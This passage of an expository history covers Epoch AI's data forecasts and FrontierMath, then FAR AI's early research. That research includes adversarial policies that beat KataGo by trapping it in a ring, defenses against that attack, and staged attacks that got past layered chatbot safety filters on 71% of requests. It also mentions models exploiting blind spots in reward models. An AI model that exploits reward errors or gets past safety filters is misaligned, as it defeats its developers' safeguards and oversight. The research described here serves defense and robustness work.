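Developers did not run out of good text in 2024. That April, Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, more than Epoch's central estimate of 9 trillion words for all the high-quality text in existence. Epoch had been about right on how much text developers would want but had badly underestimated how much they could use.

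In June 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues revised the forecast in *Will we run out of data?* and explained the error. The first paper had assumed that about half of a good dataset had to come from curated sources like books and scientific papers. Other researchers had since shown that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, which raised the estimated supply about fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

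The new estimate of the supply was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. To forecast when developers would use it all, the team combined the historical growth of datasets with a projection based on compute. The projection uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token. A developer who wants the best model for a given amount of compute should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so $N = D/20$, and

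$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D, \quad \text{which gives} \quad D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\, C}$$

A training run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole supply. Villalobos and colleagues expected a run of that size in 2028 and thought the text would probably be used up between 2026 and 2032. The text could run out sooner because many developers train smaller models on more text than the rule calls for, which makes the models cheaper to run.

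In April 2024 Stanford's annual AI Index repeated a forecast that training text could run out that year, though its makers had already abandoned it. The leader of the study behind the forecast told Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, that AI companies would not really feel a shortage until the end of the decade at the earliest.

The revised range has begun, but it is hard to say how close developers are to a shortage, since few publish the size of their datasets. Models have kept improving quickly despite any shortage. Developers rely more on text written by other models and on training with problems whose answers a computer can check. Villalobos and his colleagues had identified such synthetic data as one of the most promising ways around a shortage, especially in mathematics and programming.

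### Could the measurements speed up AI?

When Epoch launched, one reader worried that its work could do harm by making people more excited about scaling up models, and asked how Epoch decided what to study and publish. *The Economist* had already featured the group's compute data in an article called "The blessings of scale".

Epoch replied that its staff announced what they planned to publish so that colleagues could object. Three long conversations about particular publications had led to no substantial changes, but on at least three other occasions staff had dropped a project or removed information to avoid drawing attention to a topic. Still, Epoch thought people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such topics. It argued that large companies already had huge incentives to invest in AI, so public charts were unlikely to change their plans, while people working on safety had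 much to gain from good forecasts. This was nearly the opposite of Conjecture's policy of secrecy by default.

The reply is convincing about the compute trends, because OpenAI had published its own analysis of training compute four years earlier and the leading companies knew their budgets better than Epoch did. It is less convincing about some later work by Epoch and its former staff.

### FrontierMath and Mechanize

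Epoch raised another $7 million in 2023, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy. In its *2023 Impact Report*, Epoch said that it wanted one or two more funders to make it more independent, and that it might do some commissioned work. OpenAI commissioned one of its next large projects.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult, unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

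Many of the mathematicians had not known this, or that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized in January 2025. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be able to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 of them as a check.

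There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, but this version differed from the one in the announcement and probably used less computing power per problem, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. Still, a developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, for example by using it to decide which version of a model to develop further. The mathematicians had also lost the chance to decide whether to help OpenAI.

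Also in April 2025, Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch, announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that AI developers can use to teach models to do ordinary jobs. Its founders ultimately aim to automate all work. Two of its investors, Nat Friedman and Patrick Collison, had also backed Conjecture. The announcement angered some people in AI safety, who felt that donations meant to reduce the risks of AI had helped prepare the three founders to speed up its development. Besiroglu stayed on at Epoch as a research adviser.

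Epoch itself left its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, in 2025 and became an independent nonprofit. Its work has shifted from the inputs to AI progress toward what models can do. It runs many benchmarks itself, so that the public does not have to rely on developers' own scores, and in October 2025 it introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into a single scale. The index assigns each model $m$ an ability $A_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $k_b$, and chooses the values that best fit the known scores:

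$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k_b (A_m - D_b)}}$$

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, including old models that would score zero on today's benchmarks and new models that would get nearly everything right on old ones. Epoch was still updating the index in late 2026. A model's score depends on which benchmarks exist, and most test skills that are easy to grade, like mathematics and programming, so a high score may overstate how useful the model is for other work.

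## FAR AI's shared technical team and its first experiments

When the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) was publicly announced in July 2022, its engineers worked mostly on its four leaders' projects. Ethan Perez had recently finished his doctorate at New York University, Adam Gleave and Scott Emmons were doctoral students at Berkeley, and Claudia Shi was one at Columbia.

### A technical team as a service

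The organization most similar to FAR was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which handles hiring and other operations for safety researchers, mainly for whole university labs. In their launch announcement, Gleave and colleagues wrote that BERI provided "operations as a service" and FAR "a technical team as a service". BERI mostly hired people its partners had asked for, while FAR recruited, trained and managed its own engineers, who then worked on individual scientists' research agendas. If too many scientists wanted help, FAR's leaders would choose the agendas they found most promising.

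The help was free at first, but FAR planned to charge heavy users at cost. It hired the engineers as contractors, usually for 6 to 12 months, because its fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, did not let it hire employees directly. In its job advertisement *Operations Manager* (2022), FAR reported the equivalent of six full-time staff and said there was room to grow at least tenfold.

Jaan Tallinn's fund awarded FAR about $1.1 million in its two 2022 rounds. Open Philanthropy followed its first grant of October 2021 with $463,693 over 18 months for Perez's research on misalignment in language models. In December 2022 it added $625,000 for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*.

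FAR became a separate legal entity in October 2022, according to its financial disclosure page, *We are committed to transparency*. The announcement named the four researchers as leaders, but FAR's website now lists Gleave and Karl Berzins as co-founders, and the announcement did not mention Berzins. It is probably fairest to say that the four researchers started the project and that Gleave and Berzins built the organization it became.

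FAR soon had its own research agendas. In August 2022, Gleave suggested that it might eventually bring research leaders in-house. By December 2023, under the name FAR AI, it did most of its research itself, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). Five of its 12 staff were technical, and the others ran workshops, communications and a coworking space in Berkeley with about 40 members. Part of the original model continued through two later Open Philanthropy grants, of $645,750 and $2.4 million, which paid for independent researchers to work with Perez as their mentor.

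### Learning from written comments

The comparisons behind reinforcement learning from human feedback show which of two summaries a person prefers but not what is wrong with the other one. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tried written comments instead:

1. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, summarized a Reddit post.
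2. A person wrote a comment on how to improve the summary.
3. The model wrote 20 revisions based on the comment.
4. Another model converted the comment and the revisions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the researchers kept the revision closest to the comment.
5. After doing this for 100 posts, the researchers trained GPT-3 on the revisions they had kept.

The fourth step makes sense because a comment often describes what a better summary would contain. A revision that resembles the comment has therefore probably followed it.

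The researchers then had people rank summaries of 100 new posts. They preferred the trained model's summaries to human ones 51% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 19% for ordinary GPT-3 and 35% for InstructGPT, but 44% for GPT-3 trained on InstructGPT's first drafts without any comments. The comments therefore explain only part of the improvement. Each of these figures has a standard error of 4 or 5 percentage points. "Human level" is a modest standard here, since the human summaries were written by Reddit users for their own posts.

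The evidence that the model used the comments is stronger. The revisions the researchers kept included at least one point from the comment 72% of the time, compared with 15% when the model revised its draft without seeing the comment. The ability to use comments depended on the model's size. In a simpler test, which involved removing particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model got 38.5% of the sentences exactly right and the next largest got 8.7%.

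FAR's announcement presented this work as its own, but the paper lists Perez and most of his co-authors at New York University and does not mention FAR. Two of them thanked Open Philanthropy for funding, which may have come from the grant for Perez's engineers. The work was more a founder's project that FAR grew out of than research FAR had led. A follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), also trained a model to write the comment itself before writing the improved summary. FAR later reported that learning from comments was especially useful for generating code.

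### Why a model should stay close to its starting point

Another early paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explained the KL penalty, a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback that many people used without knowing quite why it worked. A model trained only to maximize its average reward does best by writing the single highest-scoring text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse. It would be a problem even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly, because nobody wants a model that can write only one thing.

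Developers avoid this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The new model $\pi$ then has to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model under this rule is

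$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, a model that can give only two answers might give the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, with rewards of 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the first answer gets a weight of $0.9 \times e^0 = 0.9$ and the second gets $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$. Dividing both by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45, so the better answer becomes much more common without eliminating the other. The better answer's probability would be over 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$, but only about 12% with $\beta = 5$.

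The proof is short. Solving the second formula for the reward gives $r(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the first formula gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every model. The second is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ must be the best model.

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the strength of the evidence. Here the original model is the prior and the reward acts as the evidence. Korbak and his co-authors thought this view useful because it separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. For example, developers who want a chatbot never to curse can set the probability of every text containing a curse to zero and keep the relative probabilities of all other texts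 the same. They could then train the model to approximate that target, or discard any answer containing a curse and generate another.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) builds on the paper but notes that researchers who treat decision-making as a kind of inference already knew its mathematical result. The paper also takes the reward as given, so a model can still exploit mistakes in the reward. The penalty may matter less in practice than in theory. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), it often makes little difference compared with stopping the training once the model has moved a certain distance. Tomasz Korbak, the lead author, was at the University of Sussex and New York University, and FAR's connection was again through Perez.

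### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually get better at a task as they get larger. Perez and others wanted to find tasks at which larger models do worse, since more scaling would make such problems more serious. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to collect examples, which *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes. Ian McKenzie worked at FAR and New York University, so FAR was much more directly involved in this project than in the first two.

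Each entry needed at least 300 test questions, results on GPT-3 models of different sizes and an argument for why the task mattered. The organizers also ran the entries on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by finding a quirk of GPT-3. They offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. The contest drew 99 entries over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes, one more than planned, and none met the criteria for a larger prize. The organizers sorted the winners by the likely cause of the problem:

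- **Memorized text.** One task asked models to repeat a sentence with a mistake in it, and larger models were more likely to correct the mistake. Another redefined $\pi$ as 462 and asked questions that depended on the new value.
- **Imitation of bad reasoning.** Given "if P then Q" and "Q is false", models had to conclude that P is false. Their training text probably contains many people getting this wrong.
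- **An easier task in the way.** One entry added "not" to ordinary quiz questions, which tempted models to answer the original question.
- **Misleading examples.** Models had to judge whether a bet was worth taking. In the examples they saw first, every good bet had won and every bad one had lost, but in the final question the outcome went the other way.

People found the tasks easy, agreeing with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

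*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported that on six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with size at first but rose again in the largest models. A plausible explanation is that medium-sized models are capable enough to be misled by the distraction, while only larger ones can ignore it. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend flat or U-shaped on the tasks that had still shown inverse scaling. The opposite pattern appeared in a task that tested whether models could ignore instructions hidden in their input, where performance improved with size and then got worse.

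The prize therefore gave only weak support to the fear that larger models would get worse in important ways. In *2023 Alignment Research Updates from FAR AI*, FAR wrote that it had "fortunately" found only limited examples. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) nevertheless built on the prize with tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

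FAR's best-known early result was an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search looks ahead from the current position. The amount of search is usually measured in "visits" per move. Without any search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

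In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program by playing it against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It started against early versions of KataGo and faced stronger ones as it improved, because it would have learned little from losing every game.

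The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo had used. It secured a small corner of the board and left stones scattered in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, apparently treating those stones as dead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a common scoring system for Go programs, KataGo got no points for an area that still had enemy stones in it.

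Go players were unimpressed by the first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. In a LessWrong discussion of it, one reader pointed out that KataGo would have won under the rules people normally use, in which players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Tony Wang, the lead author, answered that this was a technicality, but one that KataGo's training had covered. Another reader replied that KataGo had trained on a modified version of the rules that did not require it to capture dead stones. The trick also stopped working when KataGo searched a little, with a limit of around 8 visits according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

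To address this valid objection, the researchers changed KataGo so that it could not pass while the result was still open. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the modified program, and it found a real weakness in KataGo's play. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

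The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo without search and 95.7% with 4,096 visits. Against the ordinary version it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, so the modification had not caused the weakness. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move. The adversary was still bad at Go, and Wang, a novice, beat it easily.

People could also copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat KataGo without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*. He also beat another KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Others used the same method on several other leading Go programs.

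Wang was at MIT, where he developed the search method and ran many of the experiments. Gleave managed the project, and four of the other authors worked at FAR. It was a joint project, but much closer to FAR's own research than the language feedback or KL papers were.

### Attempts at a defense

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

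Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a study that FAR led and mostly paid for, tested this defense and two others. In one, an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the team trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, because KataGo's developer suspected that the original type was to blame. In each case the team then trained new adversaries:

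| Defense | Best result for a ring attack at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | Adversary won 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Adversary won 42% |
| Vision transformer | Adversary won 78% |

The defenses helped. One adversary's win rate against the nine-round program fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. But the final adversary of the nine rounds had needed only 26% as much computing power as the program it attacked, and a human can learn to avoid the ring after a short explanation. Defending against a known attack took few resources, but the programs still failed against small variations on it.

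This matters for AI alignment because the network that scores outputs in reinforcement learning from human feedback may have blind spots like KataGo's, which the model in training could learn to exploit. Go should be an easy case, since the rules are simple and the programs are far better than any human. Wang and his colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but the result is good evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and still fail badly against an opponent that looks for its mistakes.

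### FAR AI in 2025 and 2026

FAR later applied the same approach to language models. In 2025, a team that included McKenzie and Tom Tseng, the lead author of the Go defense study, built a set of filters to stop a chatbot from helping with dangerous requests. The filters blocked every attack in an initial test on requests related to catastrophic misuse. The team then attacked the filters one layer at a time and got through on 71% of the requests.

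The organization has grown quickly. It had $24.3 million in revenue and $8.6 million in expenses in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*. In July 2026 its team page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, listed 43 staff, 20 of them technical. Gleave is still chief executive, Emmons and Perez are no longer on the list, and Shi is listed as an outside collaborator.

FAR now describes itself as an AI security nonprofit, in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*. Besides its own research, it makes grants, runs events, advises governments and tests companies' models before release. It charges AI developers for this work where practical but limits their payments to 10% of its revenue. It says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish, but it signs confidentiality agreements, so it often cannot discuss what it finds in unreleased models.
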